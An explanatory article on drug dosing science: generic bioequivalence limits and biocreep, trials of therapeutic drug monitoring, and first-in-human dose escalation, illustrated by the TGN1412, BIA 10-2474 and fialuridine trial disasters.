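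The panel suspected that many failures had gone unnoticed. Patients differ so much in how they absorb and remove a drug that a doctor who sees a low level can easily attribute it to the patient instead of the tablet. Titration makes failures easier to miss, because the doctor raises the dose, the level recovers, and nobody has a reason to investigate the product.

### The limits for a generic

To get a generic approved, a manufacturer usually has to show that it is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that the two products give similar enough blood levels. Healthy volunteers typically take a single dose of each product on separate occasions. Researchers measure the drug in their blood over time, then compare the two products' peak levels and total exposure (the area under the curve of blood level against time).

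For most drugs, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two products must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical as ratios, since 80% is 1 divided by 1.25.

Birkett warns against reading this as permission for a generic to deliver 20% less or 25% more than the original. The whole confidence interval has to fit, so the average must be well inside the limits. In a study where each of n volunteers takes both products once, the interval runs from the average ratio divided by k to the average ratio multiplied by k, where

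k = e^(t × s × √(2/n))

Here s is the variation within a person from one dose to the next, on a logarithmic scale, and t is a statistical constant of about 1.7. With 24 volunteers and 20% variation, k is about 1.10. The generic then passes only if the average is between 88% and 113%.

European regulators narrow the limits for total exposure to 90.00–111.11% for narrow-margin drugs. According to Liu and colleagues, they apply the same limits to the peak level if the peak is particularly important for safety, benefit or monitoring, and otherwise keep its limits at 80–125%. In the study just described, a generic would have to match the original to within 1% to meet the narrower limits. With 80 volunteers, it could differ by about 5% and still pass, so the narrower limits also require larger studies.

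### Two generics compared with each other

Regulators compare each generic with the original, not with other generics. Suppose two of them go through the 24-volunteer study with these results for total exposure:

| | Average, compared with the original | 90% confidence interval | Within 80–125%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic A | 90% | 82–99% | Yes |
| Generic B | 112% | 102–124% | Yes |

Generic A delivers 90% as much drug as the original, and generic B delivers 112%. A patient who titrates on A and then switches to B gets 24% more drug (112/90 = 1.24), although each product is within 12% of the original. Liu and colleagues call the risk from successive switches of this kind "biocreep".

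For most drugs, the blood level would also rise by 24%. With phenytoin it could rise far more, and the Belgian *Recommendations for the treatment of epilepsy in adult patients in general practice* single it out for this reason. If the patient with a Vmax of 490 mg absorbs 350 mg a day from generic A, the level is 10 mg/L. Absorbing 24% more would raise the level to about 32 mg/L.

Birkett argues that two approved generics would be very unlikely to fail a direct comparison, because most averages are close to 100%. That is probably true of most pairs, and the example deliberately uses two products near opposite ends of the passing range. But Birkett also thought tighter limits might be appropriate for narrow-margin drugs, and noted that Australia had no generic digoxin or phenytoin in 2003. Australia's good record with generics therefore provides little evidence about these two drugs.

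### Variation within one person

Two products can deliver the same average amount of a drug but differ in consistency. Suppose one delivers the same amount every time, while the other delivers 80% of that amount on some days and 120% on others. A patient on the second product has a less steady blood level, and a doctor who adjusts the dose after one blood test may be correcting for an unusual day.

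To detect this, the FDA asks for a study in which each volunteer takes the original twice and the generic twice, so that researchers can see how much a person's level varies between two doses of the same product. The generic must pass the ordinary 80–125% test, and its levels must not vary much more within a person than the original's do. It must also meet a second set of limits, which are tighter the less the original varies. If the original varies by about 10% within a person, these limits are roughly 90–111%. China uses a similar design for some narrow-margin drugs.

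Regulators can also control how much drug goes into each capsule. For generic tacrolimus, FDA guidance requires the average content of ten capsules to be between 95% and 105% of the labelled amount. Differences of this size can matter for phenytoin. *Double-blind randomized study comparing brand-name and generic phenytoin monotherapy* found higher blood levels on the generic, whose capsules contained 104.6% of the labelled amount, compared with 99.2% for the brand-name capsules. The difference in content was enough to explain the higher levels. For the patient with a Vmax of 490 mg who absorbs 400 mg a day, 5.4% more drug would raise the level from 18 to about 25 mg/L.

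### The tacrolimus downgrade

The FDA approved Accord Healthcare's generic tacrolimus capsules in August 2011. It classified tacrolimus as narrow-margin that year and recommended a stricter study design in 2012. Transplant specialists worried about the generics it had already approved, so the agency paid for several studies.

These studies suggested that Accord's capsules could produce a higher peak blood level of tacrolimus than the original brand, Prograf. High levels of tacrolimus can damage the kidneys and cause high blood pressure, tremors or seizures. In September 2023 the FDA (2023) changed the capsules' rating from AB, which means pharmacists can substitute them for the original, to BX, which means there isn't enough evidence to show they are equivalent. Doctors could still prescribe the capsules, but the agency no longer recommended that pharmacists substitute them automatically.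 Citeline's *FDA Change In Bioequivalence Requirements Leads To Downgrade Of Accord’s Generic Tacrolimus* reported that five other generics had no problems.

Routine monitoring would probably have missed the difference, because doctors usually dose tacrolimus by its trough level. In an FDA simulation of a patient switching from Accord's capsules to Prograf, total exposure fell by about 9%, but the trough fell by only about 5%, too little to stand out from ordinary variation. A doctor could keep the trough on target with either product without detecting the higher peak.

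It isn't clear that the higher peaks harmed anyone. In *Questions and Answers Regarding Tacrolimus Oral Capsules (Generic of Prograf)*, FDA told patients it knew of no increase in adverse events. It also found no greater risk of rejection in patients whose troughs were on target. The agency advised patients not to change their treatment without consulting a health professional.

### Whether switching harms patients

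Switching products doesn't seem to measurably harm most patients, though much of the evidence concerns levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug that regulators don't usually class as narrow-margin. *Evaluating Therapeutic Equivalence of Generic and Original Levetiracetam in Patients with Epilepsy* followed patients at a Thai hospital that had switched everyone to a generic. The average number of seizures didn't change significantly over six months. About 17% of patients had more seizures, though others presumably had fewer. There was no comparison group, so it's unclear how many would have got worse without the switch.

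Some patients may feel worse because they expect to, which is called the nocebo effect. *Nocebo in Biosimilars and Generics in Neurology* describes a study of 245 patients who had to switch to generic levetiracetam. About 20% had more seizures, and 43% went back to the original. In a smaller study, 36 patients chose to switch, and 33 had no seizures or side effects. Having a choice may have helped, but these patients had already been seizure-free for at least six months, so they were likely to do well on either product.

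In 2018 the maker of Dilantin, a brand of phenytoin, made small changes to the fillers in its capsules, and a study found the new version bioequivalent to the old. About 3,900 patients in New Zealand took the 100 mg capsules that year and 1,100 took the 30 mg ones. Medsafe's *Phenytoin (Dilantin) capsules formulation change* (2019) describes three reports of seizures after the change. All three patients had previously gone a long time without a seizure, and all had low phenytoin levels.

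Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator, credits close monitoring for the small number of cases. It may be right, but doctors don't report every seizure, and some patients would have had one without the switch. In one of the three cases, a blood test four days after the switch showed a low drug level. The doctor raised the dose, but the patient still had a prolonged, life-threatening seizure.

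### When to measure again

For epilepsy drugs, several guidelines cited in *Potential problems and recommendations regarding substitution of generic antiepileptic drugs* recommend a blood test after a switch, and ideally one before. Without the earlier result, a doctor can't tell whether the new product changed the patient's level. According to the review, two tests aren't always practical or affordable.

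The second test has to wait until the level has had time to change. Dilantin's manufacturer recommended testing 7 to 10 days after the switch. That may be too soon to show the full effect if the patient absorbs more from the new product, because a rising phenytoin level can take weeks or months to settle. If the level is higher than it was before the switch, another test a few weeks later makes sense.

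Even two well-timed tests can miss a modest difference. If a patient's level varies by 15% from test to test, the second result can be up to 50% higher than the first by chance, so a 24% difference between two generics wouldn't stand out. Medsafe advises against changing a patient's brand of phenytoin if it can be avoided.

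## Trials of whether monitoring improves outcomes

Guidelines recommend measuring blood levels after some switches between products, and at regular intervals for many drugs, but few trials have tested whether patients do better as a result. In those trials, scheduled testing seemed to help patients who were already stable on infliximab, an antibody drug that reduces inflammation, but made no clear difference for people with epilepsy or sepsis.

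### Why there are so few trials

Monitoring spread in the 1960s, when early studies suggested that it made a few dangerous drugs safer. Laboratories later began monitoring other drugs, but randomised trials had tested the benefit of monitoring for few of them.

A trial of monitoring has to leave some patients' levels unmeasured, and doctors who already accept a target range may refuse to do that. Buclin and colleagues wanted to test monitoring of efavirenz, an HIV drug, by adjusting the dose to the blood level in only half the patients. The doctors who would have enrolled the patients assumed that monitoring was beneficial, which the trial was meant to test, and thought it unethical to deny it to anyone.

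These trials are also hard to fund. Drug companies dislike monitoring because it complicates prescribing, and public funders see little reason to improve the use of a product that someone else profits from. The maker of the leukaemia drug imatinib promoted blood tests after a rival drug appeared in 2006, hoping to keep patients on its own. In 2010 the FDA warned the company to stop making claims it couldn't support. By then the company also sold a successor to imatinib and had less reason to promote monitoring. Its support for a Swiss trial of monitoring ended in 2011, and the trial never reached its planned size.

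Researchers can ask three different things about monitoring:

1. Does it bring more patients' levels into the target range?
2. Do patients have fewer seizures, relapses or side effects?
3. Does testing everyone on a schedule work better than testing only when there is a reason, such as a relapse, a side effect or suspected missed doses?

A rough formula connects the range to the outcome:

benefit = (share in range with monitoring − share in range without) × (risk out of range − risk in range)

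It assumes that a patient whose level moves into range then has the same lower risk as patients already in range. If the level has little to do with the outcome, the second bracket is close to zero and controlling the level better does little to improve the outcome.

### Epilepsy drugs

Cochrane's *Therapeutic monitoring of antiepileptic drugs for epilepsy*, a review with searches up to 2010, found only one trial that met its criteria. Doctors chose a drug for each of 180 newly diagnosed patients and adjusted the dose with or without using blood levels. In the monitored group, 60% went a year without a seizure, compared with 61% in the other group. Side effects were about equally common, at 48% and 47%.

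With about 90 patients in each group, these figures are compatible with anything from 13 more remissions per 100 patients to 15 fewer. The trial also provides little evidence about phenytoin, whose level is hard to predict from the dose, because only a small minority of the patients took it (Bongiovanni, 2000, *A multicenter randomized controlled trial on the clinical impact of therapeutic drug monitoring*).

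Aícua-Rapún, André and colleagues, in *Therapeutic drug monitoring newer antiepileptic drugs*, studied 151 adults in Lausanne who were starting a newer drug, such as lamotrigine or levetiracetam, or needed a change of dose. Everyone gave blood at every visit. For half of them, the doctor saw the drug level within a day. For the others, the laboratory withheld the result unless treatment failed, meaning repeated seizures, a prolonged seizure, or a need to add or stop a drug. Over a year, 58% of the first group and 53% of the second avoided failure, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

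The test results barely changed how often doctors adjusted doses, which they did 43 times when they could see the levels and 38 times when they couldn't. The levels were also a poor guide to who was doing well. Of the patients with at least half their results in the reference range, 52% avoided failure, compared with 59% of those with fewer results in range. The level needed to stop seizures varies from person to person, so a range drawn from many patients may not suit an individual.

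Pregnancy should be a better case for monitoring, because the body often clears epilepsy drugs faster, so their blood levels fall. *AntiEpileptic drug Monitoring in PREgnancy (EMPiRE)* describes a double-blind trial at 50 British maternity units. Researchers randomised only women whose level had dropped by more than 25%, according to a later analysis of the same data, *Lamotrigine serum concentrations as longitudinal biomarkers for seizure risk prediction*. Doctors saw the levels of one group and treated the other on clinical signs alone. Among 263 women, the risk of a first seizure was 18% lower with monitoring, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 20% higher. Aícua-Rapún and colleagues still recommend monitoring in pregnancy, though the EMPiRE results don't support that advice or rule it out.

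### Infliximab

Doctors give infliximab by infusion for arthritis, psoriasis and inflammatory bowel disease. Many patients respond at first and then relapse, sometimes because their immune systems make antibodies against the drug. Two Norwegian trials, both called NOR-DRUM, tested scheduled monitoring at different stages of treatment.

*Effect of Therapeutic Drug Monitoring vs Standard Therapy During Infliximab Induction* (2021) reports NOR-DRUM A, a trial of about 400 patients who were just starting infliximab. After 30 weeks, 50.5% of the monitored group were in remission, compared with 53.0% of those on standard treatment. Monitoring did reduce infusion reactions.

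*Effect of Therapeutic Drug Monitoring vs Standard Therapy During Maintenance Infliximab Therapy* (Syversen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2021) reports NOR-DRUM B, a trial of 458 patients who had already been on infliximab for between 30 weeks and three years. In the monitored group, a laboratory measured the trough level and any antibodies to the drug at each infusion. A computer program then recommended a dose and interval to keep the level between 3 and 8 mg/L, or advised stopping the drug if there were too many antibodies. In the other group, doctors relied on their judgement and saw no levels. Over a year, 73.6% of monitored patients kept their disease under control, compared with 55.9% of the others, a difference of about one patient in six.

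Monitored patients received the same average dose as the comparison group (4.8 mg per kilogram) and had the same median level (5.8 mg/L). The program lowered the dose for patients who had too much of the drug and raised it for patients who had too little, and levels varied far less by the end.

The size of the benefit is less certain than it looks, because patients and doctors knew who was being monitored. A flare could count as "worsening" if patient and doctor agreed that it needed a major change of treatment, and patients who knew that nobody was checking their drug level may have been quicker to report one. These agreed flares were more common in the unmonitored group, though leaving them out didn't change the overall result. By the final visit, the two groups were about equally well on nearly every measure, probably because doctors had treated the flares. Monitoring seems to have prevented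 some temporary worsening, but nobody knows whether it prevents lasting damage.

Two earlier trials in bowel disease, TAXIT and TAILORIX, found no significant benefit on their main measures. TAXIT enrolled 263 patients and adjusted doses to bring drug levels into the target range, then randomly assigned 251 of the patients to dosing by level or by symptoms. A year later, 69% of those dosed by level and 66% of those dosed by symptoms were in remission. Much of the benefit of monitoring may have come from the initial adjustment, which both groups received.

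Zeraatkar, Pitre and colleagues (2024) pooled the trials in *Proactive therapeutic drug monitoring of biologic drugs*. For patients settled on infliximab, they estimate that scheduled monitoring keeps 146 more in every 1,000 well for a year, with a confidence interval from 78 to 224. They rate the certainty of this evidence as low, and about half the patients came from NOR-DRUM B. They found no convincing evidence that monitoring helps at the start of infliximab treatment, or that it helps patients on adalimumab, a similar drug.

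### Antibiotics in intensive care

Patients with sepsis clear antibiotics at very different rates, and too low a level could be fatal. *Effect of therapeutic drug monitoring-based dose optimization of piperacillin/tazobactam* (Hagel, Bach and colleagues, 2022) reports a German trial called TARGET, in which all patients received the antibiotic as a continuous drip. Doctors adjusted one group's dose each day, aiming for four times the concentration that stops the bacteria from growing, and gave the other group a fixed dose.

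Among 249 patients, the average organ-failure score was 7.9 with monitoring and 8.2 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the monitored patients and 25.8% of the others had died, which was also not a statistically significant difference. Jena University Hospital, which led the trial, called for larger studies of which patients benefit.

In TARGET, monitoring raised the share of levels on target by about 23 percentage points. If being on target cut a patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, which would be a very large effect for a dose adjustment, monitoring would save about 2.3 patients in 100, and a trial would need roughly 11,000 patients to detect that reliably. TARGET also included many people who had little to gain. *Comparative Impact of an Optimized PK/PD Target Attainment of Piperacillin-Tazobactam vs. Meropenem* reports that fewer than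 half had a documented infection with Gram-negative bacteria, which include many of the hardest bacteria to kill.

DOLPHIN, a Dutch trial, tested Bayesian dosing software for several antibiotics. *Which patients benefit from model-informed precision dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics and ciprofloxacin* (2023) reports that outcomes in the trial's 388 patients didn't differ significantly between those dosed with the software and those dosed without it. The median stay in intensive care was 10 days with the software and 8 without. The software didn't improve the antibiotic levels in patients' blood, so the trial can't show whether better levels would have helped.

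Liu and colleagues searched for studies published up to June 2026 and still found little prospective evidence that model-based dosing improves patients' outcomes.

### Voriconazole and vancomycin

Trials of monitoring for the antifungal drug voriconazole have had conflicting results. In 2012 Wan Beom Park and colleagues reported a trial of 110 patients at a hospital in Seoul. Side effects were equally common with and without monitoring, but only 4% of monitored patients stopped the drug because of them, compared with 17% of unmonitored patients. A doctor who sees that the blood level is high can lower the dose, but without that measurement may stop the drug altogether. The infection responded to treatment in 30 of 37 monitored patients and 20 of 34 unmonitored patients, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

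In 2023 Anette Veringa and colleagues published a larger trial from the Netherlands and Belgium, in which hospitals alternated between monitoring and standard dosing. They enrolled 189 patients with blood diseases and compared outcomes for 142. Monitoring made no significant difference to a combined measure of treatment response and stopping the drug because of side effects.

For vancomycin, the argument is about what to measure. Doctors long aimed for a trough of 15 to 20 mg/L in serious infections, as a convenient stand-in for total exposure over 24 hours. In 2020, American guidelines switched to targeting a total exposure of 400 to 600 mg·h/L. A patient whose level falls from 40 to 18 mg/L between doses has an acceptable trough by the old rule, but a total exposure of about 660 mg·h/L, which puts the kidneys at risk.

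Michael Neely and colleagues tried the change at one centre and published the results in 2018. Kidney injury affected 8% of patients in the year when doctors dosed by trough level, then 0% and 2% in the two years when they dosed by total exposure. The results are encouraging, but other things may have changed from year to year. Doctors measured blood levels in all three years, so the study can't show whether monitoring is better than no monitoring.

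### What separates the successes from the failures

Four of the trials reported how often levels were in range. NOR-DRUM B counted patients who stayed in range all year, a much stricter test than the others used, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

| Trial | In range with monitoring | In range without | Patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOR-DRUM B, infliximab | 30% | 17% | Better |
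| TARGET, piperacillin | 37% | 15% | No clear difference |
| DOLPHIN, several antibiotics | 60% | 60% | No clear difference |
| Veringa and colleagues, voriconazole | 74% | 64% | No clear difference |

Drug levels in Veringa's trial had little room to improve, because nearly two-thirds were in range on standard doses. The same may be true of NOR-DRUM A. Doctors give more infliximab at the start of treatment, so fewer patients have low levels, and Syversen and colleagues suspect that early failures mostly have other causes. In TARGET, levels had plenty of room to improve and did. The trial probably failed to show better recovery because recovery was only weakly linked to drug levels, or because the trial was too small.

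Monitoring results also have to arrive in time to guide the next dose. Infliximab infusions are usually about eight weeks apart, so the laboratory has time to report before the next one. In sepsis, the first day or two may decide the outcome, and a patient's kidney function can change so quickly that yesterday's drug level is a poor guide to today's dose.

Doctors also have to act on the result. NOR-DRUM B gave them a specific dose, while the Lausanne epilepsy doctors got a number and a reference range. In the Swiss imatinib trial, which compared routine tests with tests only when something went wrong, doctors often ignored the dosing advice, and routine testing showed no overall benefit. Patients whose doctors followed the advice did better, but they may have had better prospects anyway, because a doctor is less likely to raise the dose of someone struggling with side effects. Buclin and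 colleagues put more weight on an independent French trial that found a benefit.

These explanations were all proposed after the results were known, and there are nearly as many of them as there are trials. EMPiRE fits them poorly, because it selected women whose drug levels had fallen and still found no clear benefit.

### Testing on a schedule or for a reason

None of the epilepsy trials shows whether scheduled tests are better than tests ordered for a specific clinical reason. In the Lausanne trial, patients left the study once treatment had failed and the doctor had seen the drug level, so nobody recorded whether seeing the level at that point helped. NOR-DRUM B didn't compare the two approaches either, because its comparison group was treated without drug levels.

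Scheduled monitoring can catch a falling drug level, or antibodies against infliximab, before the patient relapses. But apart from its cost, it produces many abnormal results in people who are well. *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Antidepressants* (Piacentino, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes seven patients on escitalopram. One had a level below the range but felt fine, and the doctors sensibly left the dose alone. Another had no drug in his blood because he had stopped taking it, which is useful to know before raising a dose. The paper quotes a 2005 expert consensus that doctors should measure levels only when they expect the result to help solve a problem.

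### The defence of monitoring for lithium and warfarin

Supporters of monitoring reply that a lack of trials doesn't make a test useless. In *Antiepileptic drugs—best practice guidelines for therapeutic drug monitoring* (2008), Patsalos, Berry and colleagues conceded that no randomised study had shown a benefit in epilepsy, but relied on non-randomised studies and everyday experience. Dreyfus replied in *Usefulness of Measuring Antiepileptic Medication Blood Levels in Patients with Epilepsy* that doctors should know how weak that evidence is. Dreyfus has the stronger argument for epilepsy, because trials exist and have so far found no benefit.

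The defence is much stronger for lithium. Its level rises when the kidneys slow down, a high level can kill, and a doctor can't see the rise by looking at the patient. Poisoning is also too rare to study in an ordinary trial. Schou's team found nine accidental cases in about 4,900 patient-years. If dropping the routine tests doubled that rate, researchers would have to follow about 25,000 patients for a year to show it. A trial of a few hundred patients would probably find no difference, which would not be a reason to stop testing.

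The SPAF III trial, published in 1996, provides some direct evidence for monitoring warfarin. It compared warfarin adjusted to an INR of 2 to 3 with a low fixed dose plus aspirin in 1,044 people with atrial fibrillation at high risk of stroke. The rate of strokes and similar clots was 1.9% a year with adjusted doses and 7.9% with fixed ones, and the researchers stopped the trial early. The fixed doses were deliberately low, so the trial tested weaker anticoagulation as well as the lack of adjustment. But a higher fixed dose would have endangered the patients most sensitive to warfarin.

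This evidence doesn't show how often to test. THINRS, an American trial published in 2010, assigned 2,922 warfarin patients to weekly tests at home or monthly tests at a clinic. Weekly home testing raised the share of time patients' clotting levels were in the target range by about 4 percentage points, but didn't significantly reduce the combined risk of stroke, major bleeding or death (hazard ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.04).

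## Raising the dose of a drug never given to people before

A doctor who monitors warfarin or lithium aims for a range based on earlier patients' results. A first-in-human trial has no earlier patients, so the researchers have no target range. They work out a starting dose from animal and laboratory tests, then raise it in steps to learn which doses people can tolerate.

### The starting dose

In 2005 the FDA recommended a calculation based mainly on toxicity tests in animals. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, sets out its steps:

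1. Find the highest dose that causes no observable harm in animals.
2. Convert it to an equivalent human dose, usually by body surface area.
3. Use the result from the most relevant species or, by default, the most sensitive one.
4. Divide by a safety factor of at least 10.
5. Adjust the result for the dose at which the drug is expected to start acting.

Sims, a drug-company scientist, questions starting with the highest dose thought to be safe. The alternative is to start near the lowest dose likely to have any effect, called the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), which researchers estimate partly from tests on human cells. The two methods can give very different starting doses if a drug acts strongly in people but weakly in the test animal.

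Researchers now often combine several methods to choose a first dose. *Safety and Antitumor Activity of a Novel aCD25 Treg Depleter RG6292* describes a cancer antibody that patients first received at 0.3 mg. The researchers expected this dose to occupy less than 10% of the drug's target. It was also too low to make human blood samples release much of an inflammatory signal, and it kept exposure more than 100 times below the level that animals had tolerated. Even so, the researchers expected to reach an active dose within three groups of patients.

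### Small groups and stopping rules

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human* (2017) trials describes the usual procedure:

1. One person receives the drug, sometimes alongside one who receives a placebo, and the researchers wait.
2. If nothing worrying happens, the rest of the group is treated.
3. The researchers review side effects, blood levels and any measurable drug effects, including late problems in earlier groups.
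4. The next group receives a higher dose. The trial plan limits the size of the step in advance.
5. The increases end when the trial reaches a preset maximum exposure or meets a stopping rule.

For healthy volunteers, the stopping rules must apply after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but non-serious ones in the same group. A reaction is "serious" if, for example, it threatens life or puts someone in hospital, while "severe" describes only intensity. After some groups have taken single doses, others take repeated doses under similar rules.

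As in ordinary titration, the steps should be small if the dose-response curve is steep. The agency also advises smaller steps if the blood level rises faster than the dose, as phenytoin's does, or if doctors can't reliably detect a harm before it becomes irreversible.

The absence of harm in a small group is weak evidence that a dose is safe. If a dose seriously harms one person in ten, there is a 53% chance that none of six volunteers will be harmed (0.9^6). Even when all six are unharmed, the true risk could be as high as 39% (95% confidence limit). Small groups limit how many people a bad dose can hurt, but they reliably detect only common harms.

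### The 3+3 design in cancer trials

Many cancer drugs are too toxic for healthy volunteers, so their first trials enrol patients. Researchers traditionally looked for the maximum tolerated dose, on the theory that more drug would kill more of the tumour. They first decide which side effects are bad enough to count as "dose-limiting", usually within the first three or four weeks of treatment. The most common design, called 3+3, then works like this:

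1. Treat three patients at the first dose.
2. If none has a dose-limiting side effect, move up to the next dose.
3. If one does, treat three more at the same dose. Move up only if none of the new three is affected.
4. If two or more patients at a dose are affected, stop raising the dose.
5. Go back to the dose below and treat up to six patients there. If no more than one is affected, that is the maximum tolerated dose.

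If p is the true risk of a dose-limiting side effect, then

chance of moving up = (1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^5

| True risk at this dose | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule is easy to follow without a statistician, but it is often wrong. About one time in six, it allows an increase from a dose that badly affects half of patients. It can also halt a trial at a dose that badly affects only one in ten, and a trial with many steps has many chances to stop too early. Each decision uses only the results at the current dose. If the trial starts very low and moves up slowly, many patients with advanced cancer receive too little of the drug to help them.

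### Models and Project Optimus

In 1990 John O'Quigley and colleagues proposed the continual reassessment method, which uses the results from every dose to estimate the whole dose-toxicity curve. It resembles Bayesian dosing, except that the researchers are learning about a population instead of one patient.

Suppose the researchers want a dose with a risk near 25%, and think two sets of risks equally likely before the trial:

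| Dose level | Risk if patients are sensitive | Risk if patients are tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 8% |
| 3 | 45% | 15% |

If none of three patients at level 2 has a dose-limiting side effect, the probability that patients are sensitive falls from 50% to 35%. The estimated risk at level 3 is then 26%, so the next patients receive level 3. If one of the three has such a side effect, the probability instead rises to 68%. The estimated risk is then 35% at level 3 and 20% at level 2, so the next patients stay at level 2. Real trials use a family of curves.

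In simulations, model-based designs usually find the intended dose more often than the 3+3 design does. But they rely on the assumed dose-toxicity curves being roughly right. If the true curve is much steeper, the calculated increase may be too large, so researchers usually add a rule against skipping untested doses.

Better methods of finding the maximum tolerated dose help little if that is the wrong dose to look for. Many newer cancer drugs block a single target, and once they block nearly all of it, a higher dose may add only side effects. Patients may also take these drugs for months or years, so a side effect they can bear for four weeks can later make them stop treatment. Some dangerous harms also appear only after the first few weeks.

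The FDA approved ponatinib, a leukaemia drug, in 2012 at 45 mg a day, the maximum tolerated dose in its first trial. Within a year so many patients had developed blocked arteries that the manufacturer suspended American sales. The drug later returned to the market, and many patients now start at 45 mg but drop to 15 mg once their leukaemia responds.

In 2021 the FDA launched Project Optimus, which asks companies to compare several doses, preferably in randomised trials, before they apply for approval. The lower dose won't always be better. The FDA approved sotorasib, a lung-cancer drug, at 960 mg a day and required its maker to compare that dose with 240 mg. Tumours shrank in 33% of patients on the higher dose and 25% on the lower one. That difference could be due to chance, but the recommended dose stayed at 960 mg.

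### Three trials that went wrong

In the three best-known disasters, the harm took about an hour, five days and several weeks to appear.

| | TGN1412 (2006) | BIA 10-2474 (2016) | Fialuridine (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the drug | 6 healthy volunteers | 6 healthy volunteers in the group harmed | 15 patients with hepatitis B |
| Dose | 0.1 mg/kg, once | 50 mg a day | 0.1 or 0.25 mg/kg a day |
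| When harm appeared | About an hour after the dose | Day 5 | Weeks 9 to 13 |
| Outcome | All six critically ill; all survived | One death; the other five went to hospital | Seven liver failures; five deaths |

### TGN1412: a first dose that was too high

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a molecule on their surface called CD28. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg, equivalent to about 16 mg/kg in people. The company divided the human equivalent by 160, far more than the usual minimum of 10, to reach its starting dose of 0.1 mg/kg.

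Sims shows why that dose was still much too high. A simple formula estimates how much of its target a drug occupies:

share occupied = drug level / (drug level + Kd)

Kd is the level at which a drug occupies half of its target, about 1.9 nmol/L for TGN1412. In a 70 kg man, the 0.1 mg/kg dose the men received would give an initial level of about 18.7 nmol/L and occupy 91% of the CD28. Later laboratory measurements suggested 45% to 80%, which is still high for a first dose. High occupancy might be acceptable for a drug that blocks its target, but TGN1412 activated CD28. To keep occupancy below 10%, Sims calculates a starting dose of 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the men received.

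Tests in monkeys predicted this risk poorly. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, reports that scientists later blamed differences between human and monkey CD28, and may have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which binds to other immune cells. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, says that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, molecules that drive inflammation, and that this should have prompted more caution.

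Six men reacted to the drug instead of one because the doses were given so close together. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first man received the drug at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00, while two other volunteers received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006) that the headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after each infusion. Even if the first man was among the quickest to react, three others had already received the drug when his headache began, and a fifth man was due to receive it.

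All six men had back pain within 95 minutes, so a two-hour wait after the first infusion would probably have spared the other five. The company's advisers had foreseen a possible cytokine reaction but considered the risk low. The Royal Statistical Society notes that the British regulator's medical assessor didn't question the intervals between doses. According to the information sheet given to volunteers, their doses would be staggered "for practical reasons".

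The planned blood tests didn't help either. Staff took samples eight hours after the infusions and sent them to an outside laboratory, so the results weren't available while the men were getting worse. Within 16 hours, all six were in intensive care with failing lungs and kidneys. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

### BIA 10-2474: harm after safe steps

BIA 10-2474, a possible painkiller, blocks an enzyme called FAAH. In a trial in Rennes, France, the researchers started low, at 0.25 mg. Volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg without any safety concern, and another group took 20 mg a day for ten days. The next group took 50 mg a day. The published medical report covers four of the six men in this group, three of whom developed a severe, rapidly worsening brain illness, starting on the fifth day (summarised in HealthDay, 2016).

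The total dose alone doesn't explain why. By the fifth day the men had taken 250 mg, only a quarter more than the earlier group had taken over ten days. The French medicines agency's expert committee suspected that the drug had accumulated in the brain. According to Medical Xpress (2016), this would explain why a single dose of twice the daily amount had done no harm. Later analysis found no accumulation in the blood, but blood levels don't necessarily show what is happening in the brain.

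ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016) also shows that the trial had gone far past any useful dose. Animal tests had predicted that 10 to 40 mg would block FAAH completely, but in the volunteers 5 mg blocked almost all of it. Raising the dose tenfold from there could do little more to FAAH but could affect other enzymes. BIA 10-2474 began to block some of these at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar drug from Pfizer. Researchers have since found several other enzymes that the drug blocks in laboratory tests, but nobody has proved that this caused the illness.

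Blood levels were also a poor measure of the drug's effect. FAAH had not fully recovered 72 hours after a dose, although the drug had almost disappeared from the blood.

Reviewers disagree about how much warning the animal tests gave. *Beyond Body Weight* describes the animals' tolerance as adequate. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports that several animals died in tests meant to find the maximum tolerated dose, and that some were unsteady and weak even at doses below the toxic level. Deaths at the highest doses are common in such tests, but the unsteadiness at lower doses was a reason to monitor the volunteers closely for effects on the nervous system.

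The trial's staff also missed a chance to limit the harm. The first man went to hospital on the evening of 10 January, and the other five received another dose the next morning. Government inspectors later criticised Biotrial, the company running the trial, for continuing.

### Fialuridine: harm after the drug was stopped

In cell cultures, fialuridine appeared to have a wide safety margin. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* gives its therapeutic index as about 383, calculated from the concentrations that damaged cells and stopped the virus. Tests in mice, rats, dogs and primates showed no sign of liver damage.

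Researchers in the 1993 trial planned to treat patients for six months. In *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, Peltz and Glenn describe a strong effect on the virus and very few side effects over the first eight weeks. In the thirteenth week one patient's liver suddenly failed, and the researchers stopped the drug for everyone. The livers of seven of the 15 patients still continued to deteriorate. Five of the seven died, and the other two survived with liver transplants.

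Fialuridine interferes with the enzyme that copies DNA in mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. Cells gradually lose working mitochondria, and stopping the drug doesn't restore them at once. A lower dose or an antidote might rescue a patient who has taken too much warfarin, but neither could rescue these patients.

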